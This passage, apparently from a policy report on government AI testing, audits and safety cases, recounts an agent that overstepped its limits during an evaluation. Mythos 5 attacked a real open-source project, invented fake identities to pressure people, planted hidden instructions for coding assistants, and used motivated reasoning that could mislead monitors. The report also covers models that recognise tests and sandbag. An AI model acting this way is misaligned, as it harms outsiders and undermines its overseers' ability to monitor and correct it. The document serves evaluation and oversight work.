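If a model commits no dangerous acts in a series of independent test runs, the upper limit on its true rate of dangerous acts, at 95 per cent confidence, is about three divided by the number of runs. After 500 clean runs, the limit is about 0.6 per cent, or some 6,000 dangerous acts in a million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, an institute would need about three million runs without a dangerous act. If each of AISI's 297 sabotage scenarios counts as one independent run, their clean result is consistent with a rate of up to about 1 per cent.

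This calculation generously assumes that the runs are independent. If Heron's 475 runs were 25 attempts at each of 19 tasks, and it behaved the same way on every attempt at a task, they would provide no more information than 19 runs, and the limit would be about 15 per cent. Real test suites fall somewhere between this case and full independence. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and adding more runs doesn't make the tests more realistic.

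A test that finds no harmful answers can still be strong evidence about common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the strength of this evidence for a test of 520 harmful requests, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench. An official might begin by thinking a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent. If the model then gives none in 520 tries, the official should put the chance of the higher rate at about 7 per cent. If both rates were ten times smaller, the same result would lower that chance only from 50 to about 44 per cent. By this standard, Kaur found eight test suites adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

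Improving a test can provide more evidence than adding prompts to it. In one of Kaur's examples, a team of attackers would succeed against nine in ten unsafe models but only one in ten safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence about a harm that occurs once in a thousand tries. But this calculation requires the team's success rates, which the team can learn only by practising on models already known to be safe or unsafe. AISI did something similar in 2025, when it used an auditing game to evaluate ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

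This arithmetic does not apply to abilities that the testers failed to bring out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from hacking. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of the examples of a common type of memory flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. More runs of the original test would have measured the 5 per cent more precisely without revealing the higher figures.

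### From a model to a product

A hospital that buys Heron uses it differently from how an institute tests it. The hospital might connect it to patient records and email, give it instructions about appointments and let the public write to it. Whether a stranger could trick Heron into sending out someone's records depends on all of these choices. The hospital can learn almost nothing about that risk from Heron's score of seven cyber ranges out of ten.

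Institutes often deliberately test models under conditions that differ from those of a product. Lagonsin (2026) notes in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that AISI had switched off the misuse filters and allowed internet access in the July 2026 tests that produced a serious incident. Such conditions help show what a determined attacker could get out of a model, but they exaggerate what an ordinary customer would see. AISI's large study of environments suggests that a product's instructions also matter, since telling models to avoid actions that people would disapprove of changed how often they took such actions.

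Test results can overstate or understate what a model can do in real use. A real network with active defenders might be harder to attack than AISI's cyber ranges, but real users have more time than testers and may think of methods that nobody tried. Barnett and Thiergart point out that if a model answers 60 per cent of the questions in a test set correctly, testers can expect a similar score on further questions from the same set. Real tasks don't come from the set, and testers can't tell from the score alone whether the model will do better or worse on them.

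Testers can partly anticipate one difference between tests and real work, which is that automated tests favour tasks with answers a program can check, and much real work has no such answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included tasks that need judgement. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An official who knew only the coding results would expect too much of the same models in policy work.

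An institute could test Heron inside the hospital's system, which might be worthwhile for a few critical uses. But it can't do this for every customer, and the result would no longer apply once the hospital changed the instructions or the tools.

### Barnett and Thiergart's case in 2026

When the first institutes were about a year old, Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute concluded that evaluations should not be the main basis for policy. They accepted that evaluations can show what a model is able to do, and thought that evaluations could in principle measure the risk of misuse, provided that testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. But they argued that tests of behaviour can't set an upper limit on a model's abilities, reliably forecast those of future models, or show that a model acting on its own is safe.

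Barnett and Thiergart's concession that completing a task "conclusively establishes" the ability now looks too generous. METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a model may be recorded as succeeding when it only found the answer key. Testers have to read the transcript before they can claim even a minimum level of ability. Tests of hacking ability are a partial exception, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown some of the skill being tested.

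When the institutes test for misuse, they have some of the advantages over attackers that Barnett and Thiergart asked for. They can test closed models with reduced safeguards and spend large computing budgets on the tests, which few criminals can match. But they may have only days with a model, while attackers have months. They have little advantage with an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, as Barnett and Thiergart expected.

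Sceptics doubted that milder "precursor" abilities would appear early enough to serve as a warning, and forecasting has gone roughly as badly as they feared. AISI's published trends in hacking ability showed that progress was fast, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still exceeded them. Using data up to April 2026, the team that made the estimate for GPT-6 Astra expected models to be able to do 30 minutes of work without written reasoning by the end of the decade. It took about five months.

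No test can prove that a model lacks an ability. Kaur agrees that when an ability would rarely appear, failing to find it in a test is almost no evidence about whether another method could bring it out. But officials seldom need proof. METR combined a poor measurement with other scores and a long trend to judge that Sol couldn't automate AI research, and that judgement was reasonable even though no single test supported it. Such judgements are riskier when a model hides its abilities, because all the evidence could then be wrong in the same direction.

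Barnett and Thiergart wrote that tests which tempt a model to misbehave can reveal bad tendencies but can never provide robust evidence of good ones. Practice in 2026 mostly supports this for models that act on their own. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks that nobody had asked for. When AISI's sabotage tests found nothing, it wrote that this was not enough to conclude that models would never undermine safety work. Barnett and Thiergart limit their argument to methods that measure observed behaviour, so better ways of examining a model's internals could provide that evidence if companies gave the institutes the access to use them.

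Because tests can miss so much, Barnett and Thiergart recommend that companies set "conservative red lines" by committing to halt development at a test result well short of the level they consider dangerous. The hacking threshold in the US government's June 2026 order may include a similar margin for abilities that testers fail to find, but outsiders can't tell because the benchmark is classified.

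## What risks does government testing create?

When a government institute tests a model's hacking ability with the developer's filters off, it is running a system capable of cyberattacks. In July 2026, some of the agents that AISI was testing targeted people who had no connection to the test.

### The incident of 25 to 28 July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* says that staff ran seven models 122 times in all to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. In 10 of those runs, agents acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, none of which the testers had authorised.

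The most serious incidents came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. While looking for a way into the simulated network, an agent found a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and wrongly connected it with the exercise. It attempted a supply-chain attack by submitting a change that contained malicious code. It then invented people to press the maintainer to accept the change, wrote to developers directly and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants.

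Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, spotted the malicious code and warned the maintainer, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent altered the code, argued with him and used a second false identity to vouch for the first. Demir, who didn't know he was arguing with an AI, began to doubt himself until he ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the change.

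AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) reproduces, shows that the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment where a suspicious user was trying out the code.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
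| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the Mythos 5 runs, about 21 per cent, were affected. The 95 per cent interval would be 11 to 35 per cent if the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The nine runs may therefore reflect far fewer than nine separate decisions to leave the exercise. None of the other five models' runs were affected, but this is weak evidence too, because those models averaged only about nine runs each, and nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 28 per cent.

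### What went wrong

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so they didn't have to break out of anything. The access let them download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the cyber classifiers. Both choices were common in the field, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access was then standard in AISI's cyber tests. All of AISI's other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls, so its tests of hacking ability had the least restricted internet access.

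Some tasks were faulty because staff had given agents on the harder range the prompt for the easier one. This led the agents to conclude that they couldn't succeed within the rules. An agent that keeps trying at an apparently impossible task is more likely to try something illegitimate. But some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions, so the mistake explains only part of the misbehavior.

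The agents also had no instruction to leave outsiders alone. AISI had been unsure whether models needed one after alignment training, which is meant to make them act as people intend. The runs had no real-time monitoring.

AISI admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had some warning, having written a year earlier in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* that more capable models are harder to evaluate safely. Four days before the incident began, it had also published its study of cheating, in which models attacked machines other than their targets. Willison, a software developer, was surprised that AISI had no network restrictions and called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" without those restrictions or classifiers. That seems fair about the attacks in general, though it would have been harder to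 predict that an agent would invent people to win an argument with a stranger.

### Detection and repair

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that they cut off access to the models later that day and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI also told GitHub and the people affected, and published its account on 4 August.

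The response to the alert was fast, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The alert also depended on an agent deciding to use Tor. Demir, who had no connection with AISI, had noticed the attack while the agent was still running.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can flag or block an action as it happens, and a review of how it designs tests. The review included checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had made these changes, with help from the NCSC, and could resume most evaluations. The pause also had a drawback, because developers kept releasing models during those two months. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.3 midway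 through.

Other governments have begun to write down how to prepare for such incidents. Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented *AI Incident Management* at a NIST workshop in May. They quoted the US government's AI Action Plan, which calls for adding AI to existing incident response plans in the public and private sectors. The voluntary practices that NIST and its partner agencies later published cover evaluation as well as training. They are meant for companies, but an institute that runs the same models could reasonably follow them too.

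The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) covers tests in which safeguards are reduced. It advises testers to limit what an agent may do, give it credentials that expire quickly and practise emergency shutdowns. It also warns them not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and AISI's follow-up experiments support that warning.

### Did the model know that the people were real?

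During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had simply been misinformed, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

An agent on a long task periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model continue, with another program simulating the responses to its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

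With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when left to continue the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 added facts. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Instructions in July might therefore have prevented most of the attacks, but AISI couldn't have counted on them to prevent all. However, a model might give more weight to an instruction in its original prompt than to one in the summary.

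Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do real harm. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have held back partly because it suspected the experiment was a test of its alignment.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it used bad arguments because they allowed it to continue. For instance, it often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the errors had been random, some should have supported the opposite conclusion.

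The same bad excuse may also mislead a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, which would weaken containment. Anthropic analysed an earlier incident and concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed the behaviour for this reason. A live monitor is safer if it can block contact with an outside system regardless of the agent's explanation. In its October update, AISI (2026) likewise wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

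### Realistic tests and safe tests

Suppose an institute wants to know whether Heron, the imaginary model, would deceive a stranger to finish a hacking task. With open internet access, Heron might deceive a real person. If the institute allows only approved websites, Heron can still download tools and attack the cyber range, so the test measures its hacking ability fairly well, but Heron can't contact any strangers. In a full simulation, Heron can write to simulated strangers without harming anyone, but it may notice that they aren't real.

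AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, run before release in a full simulation. Language models generated the whole environment with a tool called Petri, so Astra's actions never reached the real internet and exposed nobody to an attack. The cyber classifiers were off, as they had been in July. Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had, and its attacks, like those of Mythos 5, included creating fake identities. AISI later built a larger evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios and ran it on eight models.

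Astra often recognised simulations, and Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their experiments on the July attack because its awareness was too high for them to trust the results. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real. Mythos 5 made similar statements while it attacked real people, so such statements are a poor reason to dismiss bad behaviour. Good behaviour is still weak evidence when the model recognises the test.

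Newer models are therefore making safe tests less informative and realistic tests more dangerous. An institute can avoid part of this trade-off, because a test of deception can use a simulated stranger as long as the stranger seems real to the model. Spending on more convincing simulations provides information without putting outsiders at risk. A closed network is often enough to test pure hacking ability, but the models being tested keep getting better at attacking these networks. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had built.

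### Holding unreleased models and dangerous results

An outsider could also misuse an institute's access to models. Institutes usually reach closed models through an interface and don't hold the weights, so a thief would be more likely to steal a login than the model itself. That could still be serious if the login gave access to an unreleased model with its filters off.

Each additional organisation with access to a model gives intruders another way to reach it. In April 2026, unauthorised users got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a third-party contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). No institute was to blame, but an institute that uses contractors could have the same problem. Deeper access would make evaluations more informative, but it also gives an intruder more to exploit. RUSI (2026), a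 British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts on the security of outside evaluations and produced a matrix that relates types of access to their risks.

Developers have raised their own security standards. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for hacking, which means that, given the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company isolated such models more strictly, encrypted saved copies and began monitoring everything they do, including their reasoning. An institute that runs the same model with fewer filters needs comparable protection, or it becomes the easier target. After a leak, developers could also deny the institute access to future models, since they grant that access voluntarily.

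Test results can be dangerous because records of successful runs may contain working attacks, and records of safeguard tests may contain prompts that still get past a company's defences. After the July incident, AISI and Anthropic let only a few researchers at each organisation read the full transcripts and gave a larger group versions without the sensitive information. This protects the people the agent targeted, but it means fewer people can check the findings.

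Withholding a dangerous item may not be enough if a description lets someone recreate it. In October, AISI published a study of whether AI coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information in published papers. The better agents become at this, the less it helps to restrict access to a tool while publishing how it works.

### Does the incident discredit government testing?

AISI is meant to prevent surprises from AI, but it exposed members of the public to one without their consent. One of them did what a safeguard should have done. The later test of GPT-6 Astra suggests that AISI could have learned much of the same thing in a simulation.

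AISI claims too much credit when it responds that this is "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". The test was meant to compare two cyber ranges, and ordinary network security raised the alarm. But AISI made good use of the accident. Its researchers knew what to look for when they tested Astra, and they could show that similar behaviour wasn't confined to one model. Because the original attack was real, nobody could dismiss it as something models do only in simulations.

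Companies run similar tests, so ending government testing would not remove the danger. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations built by a contractor. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. One case occurred in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. AISI found its own incident within days and disclosed it a week later, although it still had to check its older tests for similar behaviour.

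A government tester can also make reports of such incidents more credible. Pinsent Masons says some commentators suspected Anthropic and OpenAI of disclosing their incidents to show off their models' power. AISI was less likely to have that motive, since it had no product to sell and its incident was embarrassing.

The incident is strong evidence against the way AISI ran its cyber tests in July, but much weaker evidence against government testing in general. AISI is still largely the judge of how well it has corrected its mistakes. It has been giving METR the transcripts for an independent review, which should provide a check on its account of what Mythos 5 did. In August the two organisations were still settling the review's scope. The review will be more useful for deciding whether to trust AISI with the next model if it also covers why AISI left internet access open and how well the new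 controls work.

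## Can an institute audit a company?

AI companies mostly judge their own safety work, as AISI did after its July incident. In an audit, an outsider checks whether the company did what it said it would, whether its evidence supports its conclusions and whether its controls work.

A company's conclusion can be right even when its evidence is poor. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and cited an internal survey about use of the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small, and its answer options too coarse, to provide much evidence about the risk. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still accepted the conclusion, because its own tests supported it and nobody had publicly reported such automation. It would probably have disagreed if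 it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

### The steps of an audit

An auditor can judge the imaginary company that makes Heron against the promises in its safety policy, because they are specific enough to check. If the company had promised only "appropriate" testing, the auditor would have little to check. But a company can keep promises that are too weak, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors also apply regulations and industry best practice.

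The auditor and the company then settle the scope. They could limit the audit to Heron, but *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for covering the whole company, partly because a model can do harm inside the company without reaching a customer. The scope should also appear in the final report, because a company could narrow it to keep the auditor away from its weak spots.

Next the auditor needs records and people to question. For Heron, the records would include test logs, the dates of training runs and a list of everyone who can change the filters. Engineers can explain what happens when the official procedure is inconvenient. In a real case from March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR read five passages missing from the public version, saw a draft of the company's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Preparing records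 for an outsider can also reveal problems, as when Anthropic discovered the fourth of its own hacking incidents while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

The auditor also runs tests, though mostly of the company's procedures. Suppose the company promises to review suspicious accounts within a day of flagging them, and flagged 1,200 last quarter. The auditor picks 60 of these at random and finds that staff reviewed 57 on time and three late. The observed failure rate is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 2 to 14 per cent. The sample excludes accounts that the company never flagged, so the auditor also opens 12 accounts that split an attack into innocent-looking requests, without warning the reviewers. If the reviewers catch only four, the control works badly even though the company reviews nearly all flagged accounts on time.

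The company can reply to the findings before publication. The auditor should correct factual errors, such as a wrong timestamp that made one review look late, but should refuse a request for gentler wording about the eight accounts the company's reviewers missed. The public may get only a summary, while the company's board gets the full report. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes also sending the full text to regulators in some cases, and having conclusions lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. If the company trained Heron further, for example, the findings about its hacking tests would no longer apply.

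### Safety cases

An institute can audit a company more easily if the company has written a full safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. AISI has helped work out what safety cases for frontier models could look like.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (November 2024), by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, several of them at AISI, sets out a template for arguing that a model isn't good enough at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. The developer lists the ways the model could cause harm, chooses tasks to represent each one, explains how it will test the model on those tasks and attaches the results. A critic can then say exactly where the argument fails. The developer may have forgotten a type of attacker, for example, or chosen tasks that are harder than a real attack.

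Heron breaks into seven of ten cyber ranges, so its developer couldn't use this argument and would have to show that its safeguards are strong enough. *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, from January 2025, covers one version of that problem, in which a company uses an AI agent internally and worries that it might leak secrets. A team of attackers plays a hostile agent and tries to get data past the safeguards. The company then has to argue that the attackers were at least as good at this as the real agent would be, and that the safeguards will work as well in practice as in the exercise.

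Anthropic has written something close to a safety case for its own models. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk from its models was very low but not fully negligible. The company published that report with an internal review and one by METR. By August 2026 the document had grown to 186 pages. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument about misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) as eight numbered claims.

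Most of the claims belong to three lines of defence. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely or would do little harm, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It thinks its safeguards would be "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if a model were misaligned only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if hidden misalignment affected everything the model did.

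### METR's review of the misalignment argument

METR published its assessment of this argument on 20 October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could therefore judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but they couldn't check that evidence against the company's records.

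Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

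There were reasons to doubt both other lines of defence. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March, and its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness may have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment. Anthropic lists the same problem among the limitations of its August report. As for safeguards, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one.

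Some invented numbers show what happens to the argument when two of its supports weaken. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a model with hidden bad aims, the ability to act on them covertly and a failure of the safeguards, and that Anthropic puts the chance of each, given the ones before, at 10 per cent. The overall risk is then

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or one in a thousand. A reviewer who finds the evidence on aims and safeguards unconvincing might put those two chances at 50 per cent each. The risk rises to 2.5 per cent, and the main reason it isn't higher is the model's limited ability. If the next model has a 50 per cent chance of being able to act covertly, the risk becomes 12.5 per cent.

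METR's agreement may therefore not last long. Each new generation of models tends to be more capable, so a company whose argument relies on limited capabilities has to make it again every time. Evidence of strong safeguards would probably have stayed useful for longer.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company's comments but didn't change its conclusions. But the examples of weak monitoring are still secret, so readers have to take METR's word for what they imply.

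### More access, more redactions

Two weeks later METR published a much deeper investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time METR had a private version of the risk report and extensive other data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

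*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Both versions may have been accurate, but a reader of the public one would have thought the company was further from doubling its speed.

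METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An audit should bring out this sort of disagreement, since a company has an interest in deciding that it hasn't reached its own threshold.

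METR could publish everything it saw in October except the examples, but it had seen little. When it saw a great deal in November, it had to leave out most of the best evidence. Some of this is unavoidable, because the most informative records tend to be those competitors would most like to read. The public then has less evidence it can check and has to rely more on the auditor's reputation.

### Evaluators inside the companies

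METR can now examine much more at Anthropic than it did for the October review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that six people can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

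In mid-November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, while Apollo looks for deception. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, which included pre-release versions. Four specialists can go deeper than one generalist, but they could all miss a problem that falls outside every agreed scope.

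Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has.

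Money seems to be a smaller problem. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, although Anthropic could review and edit the text. In August, METR reported raising around $71 million in commitments over six months. The social ties are harder to assess from outside. METR has published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, including its finding about the early warning threshold. But in its May, October and November reviews, it agreed that the risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when METR concludes that a model is too dangerous to use, which is when Anthropic's power to end the arrangement would matter most.

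An evaluator that works with several companies can also compare them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. METR wrote private reports first, and the companies approved what it disclosed. An auditor with confidential information from four competitors needs excellent security, and METR has had two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

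### How much assurance does an audit give?

Reports on a week of interviews and on a year inside a company may both carry the word "audit". *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system. This was the best that anyone was doing in January 2026, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
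- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. It is the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers.
- At AAL-3, auditors would take still less for granted. It isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. This isn't feasible yet either.

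METR's October review fits AAL-1, because it depended on a document that Anthropic wrote. The embedded team looks closer to AAL-2, at least on the questions it studies. Neither could rule out deception by a determined company. If the company that makes Heron kept a second set of test logs on a separate server, an auditor who relied on the company's own list of servers might never find those logs.

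No institute appears to have completed a full audit of an AI company. AISI and CAISI test models and safeguards, but neither has published an examination of a company's records, staff and controls against a stated standard. AISI came closest to checking a company's own analysis in October 2026, when it and Anthropic published separate studies of how Mythos 5 had behaved in the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found it the most aggressive model they tested. The two organisations disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. A second opinion on that question was useful, but the work concerned one model's behaviour in AISI's own test and was not an audit of the company.

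### Auditor, supervisor or author of the standard

An institute could do the audits itself. It wouldn't need the companies' money, and its staff could use secret knowledge about weapons that a private auditor may never see. But if six people are enough to audit one company, an institute would need 36 to audit six, or roughly a third of AISI's technical specialists. Those specialists would then have less time to test models, and the American institute, with $10 million a year, couldn't afford nearly that many auditors. A state auditor isn't automatically independent either. The American institute must also promote American AI abroad, and any institute without legal powers risks losing access to a company's next model if it embarrasses the company.

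*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, partly on the grounds that governments alone would probably lack the skill, capacity and speed. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect to get some of the work. The paper proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. This non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. The paper also calls for auditors to disclose financial relationships, to wait before taking a job at a company they have audited, and to be paid in ways that make them less dependent on the companies.

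An institute could take on much of this supervision with fewer people. For example, it could recheck ten of the 60 accounts from the Heron audit and repeat one of the hacking tests. If its results differed from the auditor's, it could look more closely at that auditor's other work. But it would need staff good enough to notice a poor audit, and companies would have to let it see the confidential records behind the report. The field is also very small, and most of the people qualified to judge METR's work probably know someone at METR.

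The role that takes the fewest resources is for an institute to write the audit standard and leave the audits to others. NIST already writes guidance of this kind, and the work requires few company secrets. A common standard would let readers compare audits of different companies, and it would stop a company from passing its audit by making promises too vague to break. However, an auditor who wants to be hired again can interpret even a good standard generously. Standards also go out of date, and an institute that no longer tested models itself would be slow to notice.

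A combination seems better than any one of these roles. An institute could write the standard, recheck a sample of private audits and itself do the parts that depend on classified knowledge. Its own testing would keep its staff skilled enough for all three jobs. The public would still not see everything, but an official who had read the unredacted evidence could say whether a private auditor's conclusion followed from it. No outside reader of METR's November assessment can do that. Someone would also have to require accredited audits, because otherwise losing accreditation would have no further consequences for an auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that governments start with the AI systems they buy, especially for health and defence.

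## What does monitoring after release add?

An audit covers a company only until the auditor leaves, and a pre-deployment test covers a model only before the public uses it. After release, millions of people may start using the model. They connect it to email accounts and databases and try things that no tester thought of.

The number of users matters most for rare failures. Suppose that Heron, the imaginary model, does something dangerous once in 100,000 uses. An institute that runs it 475 times has about a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing this happen. If people use Heron a million times on its first day, it will happen about ten times, but these failures are useful as evidence only if somebody records them and recognises them as dangerous.

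Conditions also keep changing after release. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) notes that controlled tests can't reproduce the variety of real use, and that a model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Some models also recognise tests, which is another reason to monitor their behaviour in real use.

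### Where the evidence comes from

Officials who want to know what happens after release have six main sources:

- Company usage data show what people asked and what the model did. Anthropic's Clio tool, for example, summarises patterns across many conversations. It can't reliably tell what a user intended, and usage data don't cover privately run copies of open-weight models.
- Incident reports describe actual harm or a near miss, often in enough detail to find the cause. They don't reveal how often the model is used without trouble, and companies have little incentive to file them.
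- Complaints can bring up harms that a company isn't looking for. But people have to notice the harm and know where to report it, and the satisfied rarely write in.
- Public software records, such as download counts, are open to anyone. They show what people install but not what they do with it.
- Surveys, such as AISI's on AI companionship, cover people across many products. They depend on what people remember and understand, and often fail to separate chatbots from agents.
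- Retesting can show whether an update or better tools have changed a model's abilities. It has the same weaknesses as testing before release.

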